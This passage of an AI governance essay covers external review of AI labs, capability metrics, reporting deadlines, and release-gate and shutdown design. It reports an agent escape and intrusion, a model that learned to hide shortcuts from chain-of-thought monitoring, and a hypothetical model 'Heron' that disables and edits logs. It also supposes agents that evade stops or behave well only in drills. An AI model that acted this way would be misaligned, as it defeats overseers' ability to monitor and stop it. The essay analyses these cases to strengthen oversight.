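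OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Neither reply contradicts the criticism, because deep access to a few things is still narrow. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and notes that the company presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning that stronger promise.

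*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that affects whether the company should start its next training run, since the run could begin before anyone outside heard about the problem.

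Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, lends it devices and approves the staff it sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Debugging a client's training run is useful, but it's a different job from telling the public whether the run was safe.

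Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's for finding unexpected problems, because METR can move around inside the company instead of examining an agreed list of models and records. OpenAI has barred itself from redacting Apollo's finding merely because it is unfavourable, a useful limit that Anthropic could copy.

### Measures of how fast AI is improving

A waiting period or a halt could depend on a measure of progress instead of a date. This works only if someone other than the developer supplies the measurement before the decision.

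METR's time horizon is the best known. METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating success to length. The horizon is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. After m months at that rate, the horizon would be:

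horizon now × 2^(m ÷ 3.6)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow by a factor of 2^(4 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 2.2 during Apollo's four months at OpenAI. The models in Apollo's final report could be far behind the ones in use by then.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the 27-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't show that anyone could leave the model alone for a day. The tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers, unlike choosing a good research question. Published horizons also cover public models, and companies use stronger ones internally before release.

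In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its own agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

The overall success rate depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. If agents got equal numbers of those two kinds of task, the rate would be 52%. If researchers noticed which kind went well and made it 80% of the total, the rate would rise to 68% (0.8 × 79 + 0.2 × 25), even though no agent had improved. The rate could also understate improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work.

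In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure is the closest to what a reviewer wants to know, but it is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. If a new version of Claude applied a looser standard for what counts as leading, the share would rise with no change in the work.

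METR's November study looks at results instead. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, and compares how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have since risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain.

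| Measure | Latest result | Who produces it | Use as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Up to 27 hours | METR, with public models | Good, if METR can test models before internal use |
| Speed-up in benchmark progress | 1.9 times | METR, with Anthropic's internal data | Good, if the law guarantees the data and the rule deals with uncertainty |
| Research tasks completed | 46% | OpenAI, from its own agents' work | Early warning only, because staff choose the tasks |
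| Research led by AI | 26% | Anthropic, with its own models as judges | Early warning only, unless people outside check a sample |

Suppose a law required a developer to pause once progress had doubled in speed. Whether Anthropic had to pause would depend on how the law treated uncertainty. If the trigger was a best estimate above 2, METR's estimate of 1.9 wouldn't require a pause. If the developer had to pause unless the evidence ruled out a doubling, Anthropic would have to pause, because METR's interval runs up to 2.8. The second rule is safer, and it would give Anthropic a reason to share better data, since a narrower interval might rule out a doubling.

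### Evidence that models can distort

Reviewers rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act (the chain of thought). If a model writes that it plans to cheat, monitoring software can catch it. But training can easily spoil this evidence. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

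The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave some of its shortcuts unmentioned. A reviewer who saw only the first figure might have concluded that Google had reduced the model's use of shortcuts.

Anthropic made a similar mistake when it accidentally trained on written reasoning in some of its runs. Transluce's right to read unedited reasoning is therefore much less useful if Transluce doesn't know whether training ever penalised what the model wrote. Apollo's plan is stronger on this point because it covers both training records and whether harmful reasoning would be detectable. A reviewer can also compare the reasoning with a log of the model's actions, which doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

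More broadly, Anthropic has warned that AI may come to produce much of the analysis people use to assess AI. This has already begun. Anthropic's August Risk Report included Claude's own review of the assessment, and METR used most of its free tokens for data analysis. An AI model can read far more transcripts than six people can. But if it shares a blind spot with the model under review, or has learned to protect that model, it will repeat the same mistake across thousands of transcripts.

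People can guard against this by rechecking a random sample of the original records. If the AI's analysis is wrong about 2% of them, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of n is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

A sample of 50 records gives a 64% chance of catching the error, and 150 gives about 95%. That's a few days' work for a small team. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises the error on reading the record, which gets harder as the work becomes more advanced. The records must also be complete, and a reviewer who gets them from the company has to take that partly on trust.

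### Reporting deadlines and the speed of events

Embedded reviewers work at only a few companies, so governments also rely on developers to report serious incidents:

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened |
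| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

OpenAI's September escape lasted less than three hours, and even New York's deadline is at least 24 times as long. A report filed at the deadline would come too late for an official to stop the agent during the escape. The deadlines also start running only once the developer knows something about the incident, so the four days in July before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents wouldn't have counted.

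Reports can still help prevent the next incident if the law requires the right ones. California treats a loss of control over a model as reportable only if it causes death or injury, although it separately covers a model that deceives its developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody physically, so it may have fallen outside the definition. The EU's code is better because it covers serious cyberattacks.

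Probably none of the three rules would have required OpenAI to report the warning signs it saw in May and early July. If OpenAI had told officials about the May episode within two weeks, they would have had more than a month to ask questions before the break-in. A duty to report near misses would have helped more than a shorter deadline for reporting disasters.

### Who reviews the reviewers' terms?

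A government evaluator wouldn't need a company's invitation. The United States has one in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by November was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). After the dispute over Fable, a company that fails one of the centre's tests will wonder whether it failed for technical or political reasons.

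Experts and analysts, including former government evaluators, told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to its pause in training and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

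Anthropic's reply is stronger, because a law could stop it from setting the terms itself. OpenAI's doesn't answer the critics' objection that the companies decide what to do and how others may check it. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, raised a different objection, telling the AP that talk of existential risk pushes aside present harms such as AI's use in war. The embedded reviews concentrate on misaligned models and automated research, so they wouldn't resolve her concern.

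Reviewers' own ties are also a political problem. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to fund and accredit evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. Accreditation could hold all evaluators to the same conflict-of-interest rules, but access would still have to come from the companies or a law.

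### What would show that review changes decisions

So far, outside review has most clearly affected what companies write. After criticising Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR expected the public version to change along the lines it had discussed with the company. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model came 25 days after METR's study of acceleration. But in September Amodei had already named faster AI research as a reason to slow down, so the timing alone can't show that METR changed the plan.

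A company could show what effect a review had by recording its plan before the reviewers report. Suppose it writes on Monday that it will start using a new model on Friday with 5,000 agents. On Wednesday, reviewers find that the company's monitoring misses one kind of sabotage. If the company fixes the monitoring and then starts with 500 agents, anyone who compares the plan with the record of what it did can see what the review changed. If it goes ahead with 5,000, it should record its reasons.

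Some plans are sound, so good reviewers won't change every one. But if they reported ten serious problems in a year and the company never delayed or reduced anything as a result, giving them better access wouldn't make the company safer. Reviewers should keep dated copies of each plan, so that nobody can rewrite it after seeing their findings.

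## Writing stop, refusal and review into a release process, and testing them

A company can decide in advance who will stop a model, refuse its release or review it, and write those decisions into its release process. A committee alone isn't enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 90% for its management committee on risk and 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead, but zero for naming the person responsible for each risk.

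*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every developer publish a named decision-maker, a starting date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never used or tested its stop should say so. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if companies follow this advice, but a company could meet all four requirements without such tools.

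### What to settle at each gate

A release gate is a point that a model may not pass until the decision-holder approves. A company could define its gates as follows. The deadlines are illustrative, and each runs from the day the decision-holder has all the evidence.

| | Start a large training run | Use the model inside the company | Release it to customers | Publish its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
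| Decision-holder | Head of safety | Head of safety | Board safety committee | Board safety committee, by a two-thirds vote |
| Deputy | Head of security | Head of security | Vice-chair, who may refuse but not approve | Vice-chair, who may refuse but not approve |
| Trigger for refusal | A serious finding about the last model that nobody has resolved | Interference with monitoring, or a dangerous ability without a matching safeguard | A way round the safeguards, or a serious incident in internal use | A dangerous ability that users could unlock with further training |
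| Evidence required | Training plan, faults in earlier training tasks, results of shutdown drills | Test results and conditions, and the accounts and machines the model will reach | Internal incident records and an outside review | Tests by outsiders who have tried to remove the safeguards |
| Deadline | 7 days | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| If nobody decides | The run doesn't start | The model stays in testing | No release | No publication |
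| Records kept | Plan, evidence, objections and reasons | The same, and the model's permissions | The same, and the answer to each review finding | The same, and a fingerprint of the weights |
| Resumption conditions | The finding is resolved | The cause is known, and the repair passes tests that the training team hasn't seen | Reviewers confirm the repair, and release restarts with a small group | A new application with new tests |

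A system that is already running needs a faster procedure. It starts when an alert suggests the system may have crossed a security boundary. The engineer on duty decides whether to pause the system, using whatever evidence the monitoring software has recorded, and a second engineer on call serves as deputy. If nobody has explained the alert after 30 minutes, the system pauses automatically. The record includes who saw the alert and when, and the system stays paused until the head of safety approves a restart.

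A decision-holder can also approve part of a request. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes release decisions as covering whether, how and under what conditions a model becomes available. A company might start with a small group of customers or keep the weights on its own computers. According to the paper, some rules require companies to give reasons for going ahead. Requiring reasons for refusals too would make it harder to block a model out of excessive caution or rivalry between teams.

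*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that regulations should distinguish who may release a dangerous capability, who may authorise a particular action by an organisation using it, and what proof must remain afterwards. For example, a developer may approve a model for sale to banks, but each bank still has to decide who can let an agent move customers' savings.

### Model clauses

The following clauses would put the three goals into effect:

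1. Nobody may pass a gate until its decision-holder approves in writing. If the deadline passes without a decision, the step does not go ahead.
2. Anyone working on a model may ask the engineer on duty to pause it. The engineer must do so at once and does not need a manager's permission.
3. The head of safety must review the pause within an hour and the board's safety committee within two days. The pause continues until one of them approves a restart in writing.
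4. Outside reviewers receive the evidence when the decision-holder does. The company must answer each serious finding in writing before it takes the step.
5. Anyone who approves a step over an objection must record the objection, the reasons for overruling it and their own name.
6. The company may not penalise anyone who stops work or objects in good faith, even if the concern turns out to be mistaken.

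A regulator could make these clauses conditions of a licence, receive the records directly and fine a company that broke them.

The rules on pauses adapt a proposal in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), written for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of human-level AI. Any member of the technical staff could start a pause through a designated contact, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and stay away from the model during their turn, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but thinks early senior review would limit the damage.

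The person who asks for a pause should also hear back immediately. Perez describes a London Underground train that filled with smoke in 2013. Passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that. An engineer who hears nothing after reporting a dangerous agent might likewise try to fix the problem alone and make it worse.

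### What happens if nobody decides

The default matters most when people are asleep, on leave or unable to agree. A missed decision delays the work if someone has to approve it, but lets it go ahead if it continues until someone stops it.

Suppose a company makes 200 gate decisions a year, ten of them about steps that are really dangerous. The decision-holder misses 5% of the deadlines and otherwise decides correctly. If work continues by default:

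10 × 0.05 = 0.5 dangerous steps a year go ahead unexamined

If work stops by default:

190 × 0.05 = 9.5 harmless steps a year wait unnecessarily

If each needless wait costs $1 million, stopping by default costs $9.5 million a year. It is still the cheaper rule if a dangerous step would cause more than $19 million of harm on average ($9.5 million ÷ 0.5). In practice, the case for stopping is probably stronger, because people are more likely to miss a deadline when the evidence is confusing or the company is already in trouble.

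Railways adopted such a default long ago. In 1898, staff on London's Metropolitan Railway protected a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the track behind it, and a driver who set one off had to stop. Under the rule book that Perez quotes, the absence of any further signal also counted as a danger signal, so the train stayed where it was if communication broke down.

Stopping by default has two weaknesses. A decision-holder could block a model by ignoring the request, so a second missed deadline should send the decision to the board. If staff must approve hundreds of minor steps, they will start approving them without reading the evidence. The company should therefore use few gates and let routine work continue between them.

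The right default also depends on whose mistake is more dangerous. A company's own pause should last until someone approves a restart, because the company has a strong incentive to continue. A government's order against a company should lapse unless officials renew it, unlike the open-ended order against Fable. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose letting an outside supervisor impose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

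Companies can apply the same idea to agents that run for months. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. They cite a rough vendor-sponsored survey from 2026 in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running.

### Keeping the decision away from those who gain

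A head of product whose bonus depends on a launch shouldn't decide whether the launch is safe. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, NASA requires the people who check software that astronauts' lives depend on to have their own technical team, managers and budget. At an AI company, a head of safety who runs a separate team but gets a budget from the head of product would not meet this standard. Neither would a board member who owns many shares whose price depends on the release.

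Hastings-Woodhouse would give the decision to a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. A team would have to present a safety case before it began pretraining or post-training, used a model internally or widened the model's permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a step is safe in its particular setting. The board could approve the step only by a supermajority. A separate team would estimate the risk at each of these points, so that the people making the decisions wouldn't also be assessing the risk.

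The board would also set limits on automated research, including how much authority AI systems may have and how far they may speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI made development 30 times as fast, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes a week to a company's training software, and reviewers can check 400. After ten weeks the backlog is:

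10 × (1,000 − 400) = 6,000 changes

That is 15 weeks of work for the reviewers, even if the agents stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues say a company takes on "review debt" when it moves to the next stage without dealing with the uncertainties and incidents of the last one. A board could forbid the next large training run while any serious finding is open, or cap the agents' output at what reviewers can check. The cap is easier to enforce, but a company might meet it by making each change bigger.

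Hastings-Woodhouse's design is harder to use in a private company. A single government project would have no domestic rivals, while a company's directors know that a competitor may launch next week. A company's board could still hold these powers, but it would need members with technical knowledge and no financial stake in the release, and a regulator would have to approve their removal.

A company can also let several people block a step. Before a rocket launch, the controllers report in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Suppose five people must agree to a release, and each would notice a serious danger 60% of the time and object to a safe release 4% of the time. If they judge independently:

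chance that at least one notices the danger = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

chance of holding a safe release = 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%

Five reviewers who can each veto a release will catch nearly every dangerous one, but they will also hold up almost one safe release in five. The benefit shrinks if all five read the same report, because they will all miss whatever it leaves out.

A decision-holder who gets blamed for every bad approval and never for a bad refusal will refuse too often. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge decision-holders on whether they considered the evidence and answered the warnings, not on how things turned out. This is fairer, though after a disaster a company may find it hard to judge the decision separately from its outcome.

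### Stopping in the right order

Chemical engineers have long had to plan the order of the steps in a shutdown. A running plant holds hot, pressurised and reactive material, and an operator who suddenly cuts the power or closes a valve may cause the explosion or leak the shutdown was meant to prevent. A US environmental rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Operating procedures*, requires plants to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown.

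Industrial plants have several layers of protection. Operators respond to an alarm first. If a measurement such as pressure still crosses its limit, an automatic system closes valves in a set order until the plant reaches a safe state. Relief valves and physical barriers deal with what the automatic system misses. Engineers commonly design the automatic system so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards the safe state. An AI company could copy this by giving agents permissions that expire every hour unless the monitoring software renews them, so that agents would lose their access within an hour if the monitoring failed.

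A system can be stopped and still be unsafe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The handbrakes alone were too weak to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air leaked out, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Canada's transport ministry responded with new rules for securing parked trains.

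For AI agents, someone might likewise switch off a server without realising that it also ran the software blocking the agents' outgoing messages. A company therefore has to define the safe state and the order of the steps that lead to it. For a group of agents, the order might be:

1. Block new payments, messages and other outside actions, and hold those in the queue.
2. Copy the logs and the current weights to storage that the agents can't change.
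3. Cancel scheduled tasks, passwords and keys.
4. Stop the model and the programs that carry out its instructions, on every machine.
5. Check from a separate system that nothing is still running.
6. List what the agents have already changed elsewhere and warn the people affected.

The group is in a safe state once nothing it started is still running, nothing can restart without approval, and someone has dealt with any outside effect that could still do harm. If the agents are breaking out of their enclosure, staff should cut the connection immediately, even if they lose some logs. Machinery standards likewise allow for an immediate power cut for some hazards and a controlled stop for others.

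The shutdown system also needs protection. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the plant's safety shutdown controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. This is another reason to keep agents from even logging in to the software that stops them.

### A plan that binds everyone involved

One company may not be able to carry out all six steps, because others may run the model, the servers and the payment system. Perez proposes an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every party needed to stop the agent. The plan would specify who can call for a stop, how they prove their identity, what each party must do and how fast, what they must preserve, and who confirms that the agent has stopped.

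Suppose a bank needs 10 minutes to block an agent's payments, the model company needs 15 to cut access, and the cloud company needs 20 to shut down the servers. The stop takes 45 minutes if each waits for the one before, but only 20 if all three can safely act at once. A plan that settles the order beforehand could therefore save 25 minutes, and more if it also prevents arguments about who is responsible.

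A delay before irreversible actions would give them more time. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay between the instruction and its final effect for certain actions. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable. With a one-hour hold on large payments, even the 45-minute stop would leave 15 minutes to detect the problem and decide what to do. Holds also delay legitimate payments, so they should cover only actions that could do serious harm.

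Essential services also have to keep running during an AI stoppage. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service. A hospital, for example, would need enough staff and equipment to triage patients without the AI. Gruetzemacher (2026) adds in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable.

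### One model, from alarm to restart

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and wants its engineers to use it for about 4,000 coding sessions a day. Before approving internal use, staff test it in 200 long sessions. In six of them, Heron switches off the logging software to finish faster.

The company has listed interference with monitoring as a trigger. The head of safety is on leave, so the deputy, who is head of security, takes over. The head of product objects that the behaviour appeared in only 3% of tests and that a rival will launch next week. On day 2 the deputy refuses internal use and records the objection. Heron would have stayed in testing even if she had done nothing.

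Some test agents are still running, so engineers follow the shutdown sequence. They hold outgoing messages, copy the logs, cancel 40 scheduled jobs and stop every copy of the model. One agent has already saved code to a shared library, so the engineers remove the code and check every project that used it. They reach the safe state after 70 minutes.

By day 9, investigators have traced the problem to about 300 training tasks on which the grading software gave full marks whenever the logs were missing. The training team corrects the tasks and retrains Heron from a copy saved before the faulty tasks were added. On day 23, the new version passes the original test, with no interference in 200 sessions. But the training team knew that test, so Heron may have learned to behave well only in situations like it.

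Outside reviewers write 600 new sessions without showing them to the training team. On day 30 they report that in two sessions Heron left the logging on but deleted some entries. The head of safety, now back from leave, refuses again. The company changes the training once more and moves the logs to a machine that Heron can't alter. The reviewers then run another 600 new sessions and find no interference and no attempts at it.

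This is good evidence, but it isn't proof. With no cases in 600 sessions, the true rate could still be about 0.5% at 95% confidence. At 4,000 sessions a day, that could mean:

4,000 × 0.005 = 20 incidents a day

On day 44 the head of safety therefore approves 100 sessions a day, without internet access, and sets a date to review the results. At that scale the same rate would produce one incident every two days, few enough for staff to investigate each one. Wider use will need another approval.

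The rival launched on day 8, and the company has lost six weeks. The launch is in the decision record but not in the resumption conditions, so nobody can use it as a reason to shorten the repair. The record also shows that without the reviewers, Heron would have gone into full use on day 23 with an undetected fault.

Aviation regulators use similar conditions. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes and set no date for its return. Perez notes that the regulator lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. Gruetzemacher argues more generally for waiting for a repair, because ending containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger.

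### Evidence that the process works

A written process doesn't show that anyone can or will follow it. A company could offer five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | A good sign | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Timed drills | The system reaches a safe state before harm would become irreversible | The clock stops when someone sends the command |
| Unannounced tests | The stop works at night with the decision-holder away | Staff heard about the test beforehand |
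| Refused or delayed releases | Some refusals were costly and nobody outside had asked for them | Every delay was short or followed a public incident |
| Reviewers' findings | The company changed its plans and kept to the change | The company reworded its report but changed nothing else |
| Treatment of people who stopped work | Their pay, promotions and departures match those of similar colleagues | They left or lost responsibilities soon afterwards |

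Drills can improve performance as well as measure it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the US government's system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In the system's first year, the average time to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to under one hour, and the State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. An AI company could record how long its staff took in each drill to detect a problem, decide how to respond and reach a safe state, then publish the slowest result along with the average.

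For an unannounced test, an outside reviewer might plant a false but realistic alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The reviewer should use a spare copy of the system if a real stop could interrupt service to customers, and one senior person should know about the test in case a real emergency happens during it.

The number of stops is a poor measure of how well a release process works, because many stops may mean that staff are alert or that the company keeps building faulty systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was necessary. But a company could raise that number by proposing reckless plans and then withdrawing them, so reviewers need to read some of the cases.

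It is also a warning sign when a power is never used. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years before it collapsed in 2023. FINMA used many of its powers, but never the strongest one.

Evidence about whether employees are penalized for stopping work is the hardest to collect. There might be only a few such employees in a year, and publishing their names could expose them to retaliation. An outside reviewer could keep the names confidential, follow the employees' careers for two or three years, and interview those who leave.

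### How often the stop might fail

Safety engineers estimate the chance that a rarely used protection will fail when someone needs it. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a simple formula:

average chance of failure on demand ≈ undetected failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

The division by two is there because a fault can appear at any time between tests. On average it appears halfway through, so the protection is broken for half the interval. If a shutdown mechanism develops 0.02 hidden faults a year and staff test it yearly, the chance is:

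0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1%

The formula assumes that people need the protection no more than about once a year and can repair it quickly, and that the test finds every fault. It also needs a realistic failure rate. A valve may stay the same for years, but an AI company changes its software constantly, and any update could break the stop. If that happens twice a year on average, frequent testing matters much more:

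| Time between tests | 0.02 hidden faults a year | 2 hidden faults a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 57% |
| One month | 0.08% | 8% |
| One week | 0.02% | 2% |

The 57% comes from a more exact formula, because the simple one is inaccurate when faults are this common. A company that changes its systems every week should therefore test the stop every week, or after every change that could affect it.

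A second stop helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two independent mechanisms that each fail 1% of the time would both fail about 0.01% of the time. But if both need the same login system, and that system is down 0.2% of the time, they would both fail at least 0.2% of the time, or at least twenty times as often. HSE recommends guarding against shared failures by using different kinds of technology and independent power and other utilities.

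Drills can test the people as well as the equipment, but a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing 30 independent drills in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect record is:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

After 30 drills without a failure, a company can be 95% confident only that its stop fails less than about 10% of the time. To show with drills alone, at the same confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time, the company would need 299 successful drills in a row.

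Even those figures assume that the drills are independent and resemble a real crisis. If 30 drills repeat the same five situations, and each situation always turns out the same way, the company has in effect run only five tests. Five successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Staff may also respond faster in a drill because they know pressing the button won't stop a product launch. A real crisis may also bring several failures at once, such as a broken alarm during a power cut while the head of safety is on a plane.

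Stopping an uncooperative system is harder. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, where automatic cut-offs may be enough, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI system adapts to attempts to stop it. The reliability formula assumes that the stop will be needed at a random time. A stop that fails 1% of the time is broken for three or four days a year, and an agent that could tell when it was broken might wait for one of those days. The agent might also obey during a drill because it recognised the drill as a test.

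A company can make its drills more realistic by having a team of people play the agent. They would get the agent's permissions, know how the stop works and choose when to act. If they can keep a task running after the order to stop, the company has found a weakness that drills with a cooperative agent would not reveal. A failed attempt mainly shows that the methods this team thought of in the time it had did not work, and a more capable model might think of others.
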